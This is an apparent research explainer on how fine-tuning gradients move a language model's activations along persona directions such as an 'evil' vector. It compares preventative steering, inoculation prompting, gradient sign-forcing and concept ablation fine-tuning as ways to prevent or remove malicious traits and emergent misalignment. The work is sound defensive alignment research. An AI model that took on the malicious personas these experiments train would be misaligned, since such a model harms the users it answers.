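Adam keeps some information about gradient size because it adds up the gradients from all the tokens in a batch before rescaling them, so a token with a long gradient influences the signs more than a token with a short one. But Adam removes the overall scale. If every gradient in a dataset were ten times smaller, the first Adam step would be almost the same. The size of the summed projection is therefore a poor guide to how far Adam will move the activations, even when the sign is right.

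### One measured step

Grant and colleagues tested the link directly by measuring how a training step changed the activations. For each of 100 sequences from the "evil" data, they started from the original Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and took one SGD step on that sequence alone, updating all the weights with a learning rate of 0.0001. They then ran the sequence through the updated model and subtracted the old activations from the new ones to get the actual change Δhₜ, which they compared with the descent direction at the same token.

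The average cosine between the two was positive, so the activations tended to move in the direction of their gradients. But it was clearly below 1, and Grant and colleagues conclude that the gradient contains a meaningful signal about the change but is not equivalent to it.

The component along the "evil" vector is a harder test, and the results are mixed. The actual change had a positive cosine with that vector only at the later layers, while the descent direction, measured separately on 200 sequences, had a positive cosine with it at every layer. At the earlier layers, the push therefore seems to give the wrong sign for the change after even a single step. Grant and colleagues take most of their measurements at the 20th layer, where the push is a better forecast, but activations at an early layer may not follow the push measured there.

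They then repeated the steps with each defence in place to test whether the defended update moved the activations less toward the "evil" vector than the undefended update on the same sequence. They used the steering vector or the added prompt only while computing the update, and measured the activations without it both before and after.

| Share of sequences whose update turned away from the "evil" vector | Layer 16 | Layer 20 | Layer 24 |
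|---|---|---|---|
| Preventative steering, ε = 2 | 88% | 100% | 100% |
| Inoculation prompting | 67% | 93% | 93% |

A sequence counts as "turned away" if its cosine with the "evil" vector was lower with the defence than without it, even if both cosines were positive. For prompting, the comparison covers only tokens after the added prompt and averages over one step for each of the three prompts.

The agreement at layers 20 and 24 is strong. Both defences reduce the push along the "evil" vector at layer 20, and in nearly every sequence the actual movement shifted the same way. The 67% agreement at layer 16 is also more than expected by chance with 100 sequences. This is good evidence that a change in the push between two conditions carries through to the weights, at least in direction. It is weaker evidence about the push in any one condition, because an activation can move less toward v in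 one condition than in the other and still move toward it in both.

The test was also easier than a real forecast. Each update came from a single sequence, and the researchers measured its effect on that same sequence, where the inputs are as similar as possible to the training inputs. A real forecast would have to predict the response to new questions after training on batches of 32 sequences. More importantly, the fine-tuning runs used LoRA with AdamW, a version of Adam that also shrinks each weight slightly at every step. The measured steps used neither LoRA's adapters nor Adam's rescaling, so the check doesn't cover the optimiser that produced the trained models.

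That gap would be quick to close, since one AdamW step on the adapters takes seconds. For now, the evidence that the push matters under the real training procedure is indirect. It comes from the activation shifts after full training and the effects of editing the gradient during training.

### When the linear picture lasts

A one-step formula could still describe a whole run if the Jacobians stayed the same throughout, because the effects of the steps would then add up in a simple way. Malladi and colleagues call this kernel behaviour and define it by two properties. In their notation, f is the model's output. Linearization means that each step changes f by about as much as its gradient predicts. Fixed features means that the gradient of f with respect to the weights stays close to its value before training. The comparison between two inputs is then a fixed function, the kernel:

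K(x, x′) = ∇f(x) · ∇f(x′)

The kernel determines how an error on one input affects another, but the errors shrink as the model learns, and they can change sign. A push measured at the start may therefore fade during training, even if the kernel stays fixed and the linear approximation is exact.

Malladi and colleagues tested for both properties in RoBERTa-base, a small language model from 2019, on 14 classification tasks. They trained it on 16 or 64 examples of each class and phrased the tasks as sentences with a missing word. In 8 of the 14 tasks, training consistently showed kernel behaviour. The criteria were fairly lenient. A task passed the linearization test if the linearized model improved at least half as much as the fine-tuned one.

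In one of the failures, the model had to classify questions by type with only a colon as the prompt, which gives little hint of what the missing word should be. According to the theory, training stays close to linear when the pretrained model can already nearly do the task and so needs only a small change. On a news-classification task, the kernel worked well, but the learning rate that gave Adam its best accuracy was too large for the training itself to stay linear.

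By this standard, the "evil" data is not an obvious candidate. Before training, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct has an average loss of 3.7 nats per token on the malicious answers, or a probability of about 2.5% per token. The runs also use 4,681 examples for three epochs, far more than the few dozen or few hundred in Malladi and colleagues' experiments. But the model wrote those answers itself when prompted to be evil, so it may need only a small change to write them without that prompt. The learning rate of 0.00001, which is low for LoRA, also helps keep the change small.

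Ren and Sutherland are more optimistic about language models in general, noting that the kernel usually changes slowly in fine-tuning with a small learning rate. *Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Enables MLLMs Preserve Prior Knowledge Better* (2025) reports that they also found support for a weaker assumption, that the relative influence of one example on others stays roughly stable. That would be enough for many forecasts of sign. But *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025), a thesis that extends the one-step analysis to hidden representations, says that kernel methods have limited ability to capture how networks of realistic width learn new features. Adam is a further difficulty, because Malladi and colleagues cite a proof that no kernel can describe it in general late in training when batches are large.

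### Fine-tuning that adds a constant vector

There is one case in which the summed projection would be exactly right for the first step of gradient descent. Suppose the only thing that training can change is a vector b, which the model adds to the activation at every position. The Jacobian of every activation with respect to b is the identity matrix, so each one moves by the same amount:

Δhₜ = Δb = η Σₛ gₛ

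The movement along v is then η times the summed projection, for both training tokens and new prompts. Actual fine-tuning can change the model in far more ways, but in some cases it seems to do something similar.

*Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (Wang, Engels et al., 2025) studies cases where fine-tuning generalises in surprising ways. In one task, a model learns to pick the risky option in choices that never mention risk, and afterwards describes itself as risk-seeking. The researchers trained a LoRA adapter on a single MLP layer of Google's open model Gemma 3 12B and recorded the vector that the adapter added at each token. They took 20 tokens from a training example and 20 from an unrelated passage about the battle of Trafalgar. Almost all pairs of these 40 vectors had a cosine close to +1 or −1, which means the adapter was adding a multiple of nearly the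 same vector regardless of the text.

The one-layer formula suggests two ways this could happen. The update is a sum of descent directions, each multiplied by the inner product of its training input with the new input. If the descent directions all lie near one line, the update will too, whatever the inputs are. If the training inputs share a large common component, every new input receives roughly the same mixture of descent directions, and the update points along their sum. The second case is close to the constant vector b, and in both cases the sum over positions matters more than the individual cosines. However, this argument is based on a single gradient step, and Wang and colleagues took their measurements at the end of training.

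They also checked whether the constant vector accounts for the behaviour. Adding the average of the adapter's outputs to the original model reproduced some of the generalisation, but less reliably than the adapter did. Vectors they trained directly did better, and matched or beat LoRA on the tasks without a hidden trigger.

Work on mathematical reasoning has produced similar results. *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation* (2025) compared full reinforcement-learning runs with runs that trained only constant vectors, and found similar accuracy gains for nearly all model and dataset combinations. LoRA closed most of the remaining gaps, so a constant vector is not always enough. In *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025), training a single vector at one layer recovered a substantial part of the gain from full fine-tuning, and this held for many layers.

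These results make it more plausible that training moves activations in a consistent direction, but they don't establish that the direction is a persona vector. For tasks in which a codename stood for a real city or function, Wang and colleagues computed the obvious candidate, the mean activation on the real name minus the activation on the codename. The trained vectors had very low cosines with it. Training with five different random seeds also gave vectors that had low cosines with one another, though each worked.

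If traits behave the same way, a model could become more malicious mainly by moving in directions nearly perpendicular to its "evil" vector, and measuring the push along that vector would miss most of the change. Codenames may be a special case, since the model has to attach a meaning to a string that had none, whereas Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct can already write malicious text when prompted. Grant and colleagues also trained adapters in every block, while the near-constant vectors Wang and colleagues measured came from adapters on one layer. On two of their tasks, adapters on all layers did not generalise at all.

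## When the push vanishes or reverses

The push along a direction can change even if the training text stays the same. Adding increasing amounts of the vector to the activations reduces an amplifying push to zero and then reverses it. Training on the data also brings the push close to zero, because the model learns to predict the text. A cosine near zero can therefore come from a model that has not learned the trait or from one that has learned it thoroughly.

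### Adding more of the vector

Under preventative steering, each steered activation moves by v for every unit of ε, so the slope of the loss with respect to ε is the negative of the summed projection. This holds at any steering strength, as long as the gradients come from the steered forward pass. As ε increases, the loss therefore falls where the summed push is amplifying and rises where it is attenuating, so it has a local minimum along v where the push changes from amplifying to attenuating.

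Writing P(e) for the summed push at strength e, the total change in the loss is:

L(ε) − L(0) = −∫₀^ε P(e) de

Just past the minimum, the push weakens the direction, but the loss is still lower than without steering. So a developer who knows only that the vector lowered the loss can't tell which way the push points.

Before training, Grant and colleagues measured the loss and the gradient cosine on the "evil" data at a range of steering strengths. The loss was lowest at ε = 0.75, and the cosine changed sign between 0.5 and 0.75. Steering kept the loss below its undefended value up to a strength of 1 and raised it at higher strengths. When the forward pass also included the inoculation prompts, the minimum moved to 0.25, and the cosine again changed sign just below it. One would expect this if the prompts already shift the activations partway along the vector.

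The test was also run on the 44 combinations used to check the cosine against the loss, each with 19 steering strengths from −6 to 6. The combinations cover two vectors ("evil" and sycophancy, scaled to the same length), two datasets (the "evil" answers and ordinary answers to the same questions) and eleven prompt conditions, including one with no prompt. The summed projection changed sign within 0.06 of the strength that minimized the total loss. The chain rule guarantees this agreement, so the result mainly confirms that the code is correct.

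The position of the minimum is more informative. For the sycophancy vector, the minimum was at a negative strength on both datasets, so the model would have predicted even the ordinary answers slightly better with less of that direction. The minimum also moved when the prompt changed, and the point where the cosine changed sign moved with it.

The cosine has a small systematic bias. In 42 of the 44 curves, it changed sign between ε = 0 and the minimum of the loss on non-prompt tokens. For the "evil" vector on the "evil" data, the cosine therefore turns negative slightly too early as the strength increases. The agreement also holds only near the minimum. On a dataset of answers in Spanish, with a vector for writing in Spanish, the cosine changes sign again at strengths where the loss has already risen by several nats.

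### Defending while the loss rises

A common explanation is that both defences "explain away" the trait. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues, 2026) describes steering and inoculation prompting as two versions of the same operation. Both make responses with the unwanted trait more likely during training, so the weights need to change less to produce them. Tan and colleagues explain inoculation prompting similarly.

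If this explanation is right, both defences should lower the loss on the trait data. Grant and colleagues found that prompting does, but steering at their main strength does not. The table gives the mean loss per response token on the "evil" data before training, the corresponding geometric mean probability, and how much of the undefended trait score remained after training.

| Condition | Loss (nats) | Probability per token | Trait score kept |
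|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 3.703 | 2.5% | 100% |
| "Evil" vector, ε = 2 | 3.968 | 1.9% | 36% |
| Random vector of the same length | 3.938 | 1.9% | 98% |
| "Evil" prompts | 3.358 | 3.5% | 34% |
| Neutral prompts | 3.831 | 2.2% | 95% |

The "evil" vector and the random vector raise the loss by similar amounts, but only the "evil" vector works as a defence. The "evil" prompts work about as well as the "evil" vector, although they lower the loss. The change in loss alone is therefore a poor guide to whether a defence will work.

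The defence also kept improving as the steering strength ε increased, well past the strength at which the vector began to raise the loss. The trait score after training was 63.3 at ε = 1, 33.3 at ε = 2 and 2.8 at ε = 9, compared with about 92 for undefended training.

Steering does not always raise the loss. On Qwen3-4B, steering at ε = 2 lowered the loss by 0.112 nats, but the cosine was still negative and the trait score after training fell from 90.4 to 42.2. On Llama-3.1-8B, steering at a strength of 6 raised the loss by 3.727 nats, and the score fell from 90.9 to 55.8. In both models, the vector had pushed the activations past the point where the cosine changes sign.

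Bhalla and colleagues planted traits such as cheerfulness and overconfidence in 5% of the training data for Llama-3.1-8B. Both methods substantially reduced the traits, though the size of the reduction varied by trait. This is evidence that both methods work, but it doesn't show that steering works by making the training responses more likely.

The results in the table don't rule out the explanation entirely, because the loss is an average over all the response tokens. A vector could make malicious words more likely and still raise the average loss by making ordinary words less likely. Grant and colleagues leave measuring the loss on trait-related tokens to future work. Even so, the "evil" vector raised the average loss slightly more than a random vector did, so any benefit on the malicious words was too small to show up in the average.

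A simple model suggests how steering can defend without lowering the loss. Let a be the amount of v that training has added to the activations through the weights, in multiples of v, with a = 0 for the original model. Suppose the loss depends only on the total, a + ε, and is lowest when the total is 0.75:

L = ½k(a + ε − 0.75)² + constant

P = k(0.75 − a − ε)

Here k is a positive constant. In undefended training, ε is 0 and a rises from 0 to 0.75. With steering at ε = 2, the total starts at 2, above the target of 0.75, so training lowers a to −1.25. When the developer removes the vector, the model has less of the direction than it started with. In this picture, the excess of the vector makes the loss high at first, and steering defends the model because the weights learn to counteract that excess.

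Wichers and colleagues sketch a related model of inoculation prompting. They assume that training settles at a level of the trait that depends on the labels or rewards but not on the prompt. The more strongly a prompt brings out the trait, the less of it the model should show when the prompt is removed after training.

Grant and colleagues suggest that the loss and the gradient may summarize the same training signal, with the loss measuring the size of the model's errors and the gradient cosine measuring their direction along a chosen axis. This seems right for steering, since the summed push is the negative slope of the loss along v. A rising loss and an attenuating push past the minimum are therefore not independent evidence.

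The suggestion is more speculative for prompting. Adding a prompt changes the activations in many directions at once, and no formula links the resulting drop in loss to the push along one vector. Inoculation prompts also lower the loss more than steering does at any tested strength, so they must do something besides shift the activations along v. The prompts and the vector may well change the same errors, but the derivative does not show that they do.

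### How the push changes during training

To see how the push changes as a model learns, Grant and colleagues saved checkpoints of the undefended, steered and prompted runs on the "evil" data. They measured it at each checkpoint on the first 100 training sequences, with and without a defence in the forward pass.

In the undefended run, the cosine fell from +0.0122 to −0.0041 as the model acquired the trait. In the steered run, it rose from −0.0226 to −0.0040 with the vector present in the forward pass. Without the vector, the cosine for the same steered weights rose from +0.0122 to +0.0308.

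The simple model predicts the last result. Steered training ends at a = −1.25, so without the vector the activations are further below the best total than they were at the start. The predictions below use a value of k chosen to match the first measurement.

| Weights and forward pass | Push in the simple model | Predicted cosine | Measured cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, no vector | +0.75k | +0.0122 (fitted) | +0.0122 |
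| Original, vector present | −1.25k | −0.0203 | −0.0226 |
| After undefended training, no vector | 0 | 0 | −0.0041 |
| After steered training, vector present | 0 | 0 | −0.0040 |
| After steered training, no vector | +2k | +0.0325 | +0.0308 |

The close match is partly luck, because the cosine is not proportional to the slope of the loss. If we placed the minimum at 0.56, where the cosine crosses zero, the last prediction would be about +0.044. But the model predicts the order of the measurements correctly, and the same pattern appears elsewhere. In the steered run on pirate speech, the cosine went from −0.0530 to −0.0041 with the vector and reached +0.0390 without it. For "evil" on Qwen3-4B, it went from −0.0240 to −0.0087 with the vector and reached +0.0371 without it. Grant and colleagues studied seven traits in all, and only Spanish did not follow the pattern.

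Several of these runs end with a cosine near −0.004, which may not indicate a real attenuating push. Between ε = 0 and about 0.56, the cosine on the original model falls by roughly 0.022 per unit of steering strength. If it kept falling at that rate, it would be about −0.004 at ε = 0.75, where the loss is lowest and the push should be close to zero. A cosine of −0.004 may therefore be the value this statistic takes when the summed push has vanished. Computing the summed projection at the final checkpoints would show whether it has.

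The activations moved in the directions the push suggested. Grant and colleagues ran the trained models on the "evil" training text without any defence and projected the layer-20 activations onto the "evil" vector (scaled to length 1). Relative to the original model, the projection was 5.7 higher after undefended training and 7.0 lower after steered training. In the steered run, the projection had stopped changing by the second half, which fits with the push fading. At steering strengths of 100 or more, the activations diverge and the model's output becomes incoherent.

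The trained models' behaviour is harder to reconcile with the simple model. The steered model's activations have a lower projection onto the "evil" direction than the original model's, yet its trait score is 33.3 and the original's is 0. The prompted model has a similar trait score of 31.6, but its projection is 2.2 higher than the original's. The steered model must have learned some of its malicious behaviour in a way that the projection at layer 20 does not capture.

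The trait score also rose gradually throughout the prompted run, even though the cosine measured with the prompts present was not strongly amplifying at either the start (+0.0016) or the end (−0.0047) of training. Anthropic found that training for more epochs sometimes weakened inoculation prompting. A push near zero at the start of training therefore does not guarantee that the model will stay safe indefinitely.

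These measurements show that the gradient cosine can't be used to assess a finished model. The undefended model is by far the most malicious of the three, yet its cosine is close to zero because training on the "evil" answers would no longer move it much along the vector. The steered model is much less malicious, but without the vector its cosine is 2.5 times the original model's. This indicates a large amplifying push in further training, so if a developer removed the vector and continued training on the same data, we would expect the model to move back toward the trait. It would be useful to test how quickly this happens.

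The forecast also applies to only part of training. Most of the attenuating push in the steered run disappears by the end, so the initial measurement best describes the early steps. Steering also has most of its effect on behaviour in this period, since the trait score plateaus early in the run. Repeating the measurement at several checkpoints would be sensible for a longer run.

### Removing an acquired trait

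A developer may discover a trait only after the model has learned it. Grant and colleagues tested this case with a milder version of the "evil" data. The cosine on this data fell from +0.0141 in the original model to −0.0039 after three epochs of undefended training on it.

It is safer to say that the push has vanished than that it has reversed. The cosine is negative, which taken literally means that further training on malicious answers would make the model less malicious, but it is close to the value we would expect if the summed push were zero. Another undefended run lowered the trait score only from 34.3 to 30.3, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.15).

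Steering should still work on such a model because it adds the same displacement whether or not the model already has the trait. In the simple model, an undefended model that has finished learning has a = 0.75 and no push. Adding the vector at ε = 2 produces a push of −2k, compared with −1.25k in the original model. Training ends at a = −1.25 in both cases.

The prompt lowers the loss by making malicious answers more likely, but it lowers the loss less when the model is already malicious, because the model already assigns those answers a fairly high probability. Grant and colleagues propose that this is why prompting is much less effective at removing a trait than at preventing one.

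The comparison covers three models that already had the trait, after 439, 146 and 100 training steps. The table shows the trait score before and after another run on "evil" data. The single-prompt column averages six runs, each with a different prompt.

| Earlier training | Score before | Undefended | Single prompt | Three prompts | Steering, ε = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 439 steps | 34.3 | 30.3 | 25.5 | 29.9 | 2.1 |
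| 146 steps | 41.3 | 32.5 | 23.8 | 26.3 | 1.7 |
| 100 steps | 35.0 | 32.7 | 22.3 | 28.4 | 2.1 |

Steering removed nearly all of the trait in each case. A single prompt also reduced it, by 5 to 10 points more than undefended training did. The prompt worked better on the two models with less earlier training, but those models also used different random seeds, so the amount of earlier training may not be the reason.

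The difference was larger on a model trained on the main "evil" data, which started with a score of 91.7. Further training without a defense left the score at 91.4. Steering at ε = 2 gave a score 61.0 points lower than that run, while the three prompts gave one 0.7 points lower. No set of one to ten prompts lowered the score by more than 1.6 points.

The steering strength determined how much of the trait remained. Steered training reduced the trait by 8.9 points at ε = 0.5 and by 88.4 points at ε = 9. At every strength tested on both models, the reduction was within 2.8 points of the amount that the same strength prevented in the original model. This is good evidence that steered training approaches an endpoint set by the data and the vector, regardless of where the model started.

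The result extends to most of the other traits. Steering reduced the pirate-speech score of an already trained model from 87.9 to 12.9, while prompting left it at 80.2. For capital letters, steering reduced the score from 97.8 to 25.1, while prompting left it at 96.6. The exception was hallucination, which steering did not reduce.

Steering removed more of the trait than prompting did, as the gradient cosine predicted. On the three models in the table, steering at ε = 2 gave cosines of about −0.041, which is 2.6 to 3.0 times as large as the cosine for the most strongly attenuating single prompt. Across 30 runs on these models, a more negative cosine was associated with a larger drop in the trait score (rank correlation 0.42, p = 0.02).

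The cosine did not help to choose between prompts, as it had almost no correlation with how much of the trait each of the 18 single-prompt runs removed. On the 439-step model, sampling from three prompts gave a cosine of −0.0108, well within the range for single prompts, but removed no more of the trait than undefended training did. Grant and colleagues found a similar gap between single prompts and larger sets when preventing sycophancy, and suggest that using the same prompt at every step has an effect that a measurement at one step cannot detect.

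## Forcing or removing the push during training

Steering vectors and prompts change the gradient in many directions besides the "evil" vector, so a match between the push and the outcome doesn't show that the push causes a model to learn the trait. Grant and colleagues tested whether it does by editing the push during fine-tuning while leaving the training data and the forward pass unchanged.

### Three edits to the gradient

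Let g be the descent direction at one token position and v the "evil" vector scaled to length 1, so that s = g · v is the push at that position. Each edit replaces g with one of these:

attenuate: g − sv − |s|v

amplify: g − sv + |s|v

neutralise: g − sv

Neutralising, attenuating and amplifying all begin by subtracting sv, the component of g along v. Neutralising does nothing more. Attenuating then adds a component of the original size that always points away from v, and amplifying adds one that always points toward it. So whether s is 0.2 or −0.2, attenuating makes it −0.2 and amplifying makes it 0.2. Both are forms of sign forcing, and neither changes the length of g.

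The training software edits the gradient at every token position and at the output of each of the 28 blocks. The edited gradient determines the weight updates inside the block and then passes to the block below, where the software edits it again. Each run lasts one epoch (147 optimiser steps) instead of the usual three, and the learning rate falls to zero by the end. The other settings are the same as in the main experiments.

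Sign forcing can change the average push substantially because it prevents the pushes at different tokens from cancelling. Suppose the push is +0.03 at 60% of positions and −0.03 at the other 40%, so the average is +0.006. Neutralising makes the average 0, amplifying makes it +0.03, and attenuating makes it −0.03. Attenuating therefore changes the average by 0.036, six times as much as neutralising does.

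### What the edits did

The table gives the trait score after one epoch. The steered runs use ε = 2, and the prompted runs use the three "evil" prompts.

| Training run | No edit | Attenuate | Amplify | Neutralise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Evil" data, undefended | 90.0 | 0.5 | 96.1 | 89.6 |
| "Evil" data, steering | 23.6 | 0.4 | 91.5 | 43.2 |
| "Evil" data, prompting | 1.2 | 0.1 | 90.7 | 1.1 |
| Harmless data, undefended | 0.0 | 0.0 | 97.7 | 0.0 |
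| "Evil" data, undefended, edits along a random direction | 90.0 | 91.5 | 91.8 | 90.2 |

With attenuation, the undefended model learned almost no malice, even though every training answer was malicious. It could still write sensible answers. A judge model rated coherence, or how well-formed and appropriate to the question a response was, on a scale from 0 to 100, and the score fell only from 89.4 to 81.8.

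Amplifying did much more damage. On the "evil" data it reduced coherence to 31.0, so the small rise in the trait score, from 90.0 to 96.1, is not very informative. More strikingly, the amplified model had a trait score of 97.7 after training on harmless data, even though none of the answers in that data was malicious. This model was also badly impaired, with a coherence score of 47.5.

These two results are good evidence that when a developer imposes a push, its sign can determine the outcome. They are weaker evidence about the natural push, which partly cancels across tokens and fades during training. Forced amplification trains the weights to have roughly the same effect as a steering vector, and adding the "evil" vector was already known to make the model malicious.

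Edits along a random direction had almost no effect on the undefended model, so disturbing the gradient along an arbitrary direction is not enough to change the trait. However, the typical size of s may be larger along the "evil" vector than along a random one, which would make the random edits weaker. The coherence scores are compatible with this, since they stayed between 88 and 90 for all three random edits. A stricter control would scale up the random component until both edits changed the gradient by the same amount.

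The two defences also respond differently to the edits. The neutralising edit made steering less effective, raising the steered run's trait score from 23.6 to 43.2, whereas random edits changed it by at most 7.4 points. Part of steering's protection therefore depends on the attenuating push that the vector creates. But the undefended run with the neutralising edit scored 89.6, so steering still lowered the score by 46.4 points, about 70% of the 66.4-point reduction in the unedited runs.

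Little of the change in the gradient lies along the vector, which makes this less surprising. Grant and colleagues decomposed the difference between the steered and undefended gradients, averaged over each sequence, into its main directions. One direction accounted for 65.2% of the squared size of the difference, but its cosine with the "evil" vector was only 0.254. By their calculation, at most about 8% of the total squared size lies along the vector.

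Prompting still worked when the push was neutralised, with a score of 1.1 instead of 1.2, so it can work without any push along v, at least for one epoch. The prompted model's score rises to 31.6 in the usual three-epoch run, and this experiment doesn't show whether the push contributes to that later rise. Forced amplification overrode both defences on the "evil" data. On harmless data, its highest score in a reasonably coherent checkpoint (coherence of at least 20) was 1.0 with steering and 73.6 with prompting. It is unclear why steering resists forced amplification on harmless data but not on "evil" data.

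### Learning the trait without the natural push

The undefended model learned the trait almost as well with neutralising as without it, so the natural component of the gradient along v isn't necessary for learning it. This is consistent with the effect of attenuating, because even when that component is deleted, updates along other directions can still move activations along v through the Jacobian terms that link directions.

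For example, suppose an MLP neuron adds a multiple of (0.6, 0.8) to the residual stream. The first coordinate is the component along v, and the second is the component along another direction that makes malicious words more likely. If the descent direction is (0.1, 1), making the neuron slightly more active lowers the loss at a rate of 0.1 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 0.86. Neutralising removes the v component from the descent direction, leaving (0, 1), so the computed rate falls to 0.80. Training still makes the neuron more active, which still moves the activation along v.

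Attenuating would change the descent direction to (−0.1, 1) and the rate to 0.74, so the neuron would also become more active. A single flipped component therefore wouldn't reverse the movement in this example. Sign forcing probably works because the flipped components point the same way at every token and in every block, so they add up while much of the rest of the gradient cancels.

The optimiser can also restore a component along v after neutralising removes it. Suppose v points along (1, 1, 1) and the descent direction is (0.5, 0.5, −0.4). Neutralising gives (0.3, 0.3, −0.6), which is perpendicular to v. Adam's first step depends only on the signs, so it moves the activation in proportion to (+1, +1, −1), which has a positive component along v. With other numbers, the same rescaling could move the activation away from v. The component can also return inside a block, because the software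 edits the gradient at the block's output. The gradient then passes back through the MLP before it reaches the attention layer, and this can create a new component along v.

Alternatively, the neutralised model may have become malicious without moving far along v, because other directions may also produce the trait. *BLOCK-EM* (2026) provides some evidence of this kind of substitution. In that work, discouraging a model from strengthening a fixed set of internal features during fine-tuning reduced unwanted behaviour by up to 95%, but the behaviour returned when fine-tuning continued for long enough. Further tests were consistent with the model using other features or layers instead. Projecting the neutralised model's activations onto the "evil" vector would help distinguish these explanations.

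A push can therefore be useful for prediction even if training would reach the same result without it. The malicious answers produce a gradient along v and along many related directions at once. Measuring the component along v may show which way the model will change. Deleting that component leaves the malicious answers in the training data, and the rest of the gradient still fits the model to them.

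### Runaway activations

Grant and colleagues also forced attenuation for three epochs, using an earlier version of the "evil" vector. The training loss fell to 2.03 about halfway through the first epoch, then rose to 7.61 by the end. The projection of the layer-20 activations onto the vector went from −22.8 to −859.8. The trait score was 0, but coherence was also 0 because the model produced strings of unconnected words.

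Ordinary steering at ε = 2 moved the same projection from −22.8 to −30.2, a change of 7.4 units, compared with 837 under sustained attenuation. With ordinary steering, the projection varied by only 0.6 over the second half of training.

The difference is that ordinary training has a restoring force. As the activations approach values that fit the data, the natural push decays, and if they go too far, it reverses. The simple model from the previous section makes this explicit. There, a is the amount of v that training has added through the weights, and the loss is lowest when the total amount of v is 0.75. If τ measures training time, then under ordinary gradient descent:

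da/dτ = k(0.75 − a − ε)

With ε = 2 and a starting at zero, the solution is:

a = −1.25(1 − e^(−kτ))

This levels off at −1.25, where the push is zero. In an undefended run with forced attenuation, the equation and its solution become:

da/dτ = −k|0.75 − a|

a = 0.75(1 − e^(kτ))

Now *a* falls faster and faster. Moving away from the best value increases the model's errors, which increases the gradient component that would normally bring the activations back. Sign forcing reverses that component, so it drives the activations further away. Adam limits the size of each step, so the actual movement need not be exponential, but nothing stops it.

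A model with a single best value is too simple for forced amplification. It predicts that amplifying raises *a* to 0.75 and stops there, but in the real run the loss fell to a minimum of 2.03 and then rose to 3.29 within one epoch. This could be because the best value differs between tokens. At any token that has already passed its best value, the natural push attenuates, and the edit makes it amplify instead. This still doesn't explain why amplification destabilised training sooner than attenuation did.

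Steering can also cause a collapse if the vector is large enough. At a strength of 100, the projection ended at −862.0 and the coherence was zero. In principle the restoring force still exists at that strength, but the vector is so large that the model stops working before the weights can offset it. Grant and colleagues therefore treat sign forcing as a short diagnostic test, not a defence, and use it only to draw conclusions about direction.

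### Concept ablation fine-tuning

A related method removes a direction from the activations as well as from the gradient. Helena Casademunt and colleagues introduced it in 2025 as concept ablation fine-tuning (CAFT). The developer chooses a set of directions, often by comparing a model's activations before and after an ordinary fine-tuning run. The software then deletes the component along those directions throughout a new run and stops deleting it afterwards. For one direction v of length 1, the deletion is:

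h′ = h − (v · h)v

The chain rule gives the effect on the descent direction. If g′ is the descent direction after the deletion, then the descent direction before it is:

g = g′ − (v · g′)v

Deleting the component from the activations therefore removes the push on all earlier weights. Preventative steering differs because it adds a constant to the activations, and the gradient passes through that addition unchanged.

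CAFT was originally designed to prevent unwanted generalisation, including emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on a narrow kind of harmful data starts giving malicious answers to unrelated questions. According to *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (Drake and Eberstadt, 2026), CAFT reduced emergent misalignment from fine-tuning on insecure code by a factor of about ten in a 32-billion-weight Qwen coding model and about six in Mistral-Small-24B-Instruct.

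*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) found that deleting directions from the activations can work when deleting them from the gradient does not. Nadaf compared the activations of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct under two system prompts, one describing the speaker as reckless and the other describing the same speaker as cautious, and extracted a subspace of at most four directions at each of three layers. Nadaf then fine-tuned the model on risky financial advice.

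| Intervention during fine-tuning | Misaligned answers | Comparison run |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the subspace from activations | 0.0% | 27.7% |
| Delete a random subspace of the same size from activations | 27.5% | 27.7% |
| Delete the subspace from the weight gradient | 26.6% | 26.7% |
| Keep only the subspace in the weight gradient | 11.5% | 26.7% |

The weight-gradient runs trained only the two matrices in each block that write to the residual stream. The gradient of the adapter factor B in such a matrix is a sum of activation gradients multiplied by the layer's inputs, so deleting directions from it is close to neutralising the push at the matrix's output. Deleting them made almost no difference, as with neutralising on the "evil" data. The last row, a test that Grant and colleagues did not run, shows that the model can learn some misalignment from the component along the subspace alone,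 even though it does not need that component.

The activation result has a serious limitation, because the model also stopped giving the risky financial advice it was trained on. Nadaf notes that this is not an independent measurement, since the same alignment scores determine both results. Still, the deletion may have removed the model's ability to represent a bad character, not just its tendency to generalise from one. Deleting the random subspace was also a weaker intervention, because that subspace carried a smaller share of the activations than the persona subspace.

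### Whether setting a component to zero is neutral

One objection to CAFT is that setting an activation's component to zero is itself a form of steering. A component of zero along the "evil" vector need not mean an absence of malice. If the model's activations normally have a negative component along that vector, deleting it moves them toward the trait. Anthropic's researchers suggested that this is why CAFT worked for "evil" and sycophancy in their experiments, since the original model's activations had negative components along those vectors.

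On the malicious training text, the activations of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct have an average projection of −22.8 onto the "evil" vector. Setting this projection to zero at every token would move the activations 22.8 units toward malice on average, nearly four times as far as undefended training moved them. By this argument, CAFT on that model would partly be preventative steering, except that CAFT also removes the gradient that would otherwise train earlier weights to counteract the added component.

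Casademunt replied to this objection in a forum discussion. She argued that any constant value will stop a model from using a direction, because a constant carries no information about the text. But she agreed that the choice of constant can change what the model has to learn, and she tested the two effects separately on the two models from the original work. One variant deleted the component from the activations but computed the gradient as if it had subtracted a fixed vector. The other left the activations unchanged and edited only the gradient.

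| Variant | One model | The other model |
|---|---|---|
| Delete from activations only | Slightly worse than full CAFT | No reduction in misalignment |
| Delete from gradient only | Did not work | Most of the full effect |
| Steering that worked | Along the negative of the mean projection | Along the mean projection |

The last row comes from a follow-up test in which Casademunt steered with the average component that CAFT deletes. Deleting a component is, on average, the same as adding its negative. In the first model, adding the negative reduced misalignment, which suggests that CAFT acted as preventative steering there. In the second model, adding the component itself reduced misalignment, so CAFT was probably steering away from misalignment, and its benefit came from the gradient. In both models, she had to multiply the average component by about three to five to get close to the full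 effect, so the average shift alone does not explain all of CAFT's success.

She was unsure why the gradient-only variant worked in just one model. She tentatively suggested that in the first model, where it failed, training could still make later layers respond more strongly to the deleted directions, or use other directions that produce misalignment. In the second, there may have been no other direction easy enough to learn, so the model learned the narrow task instead.

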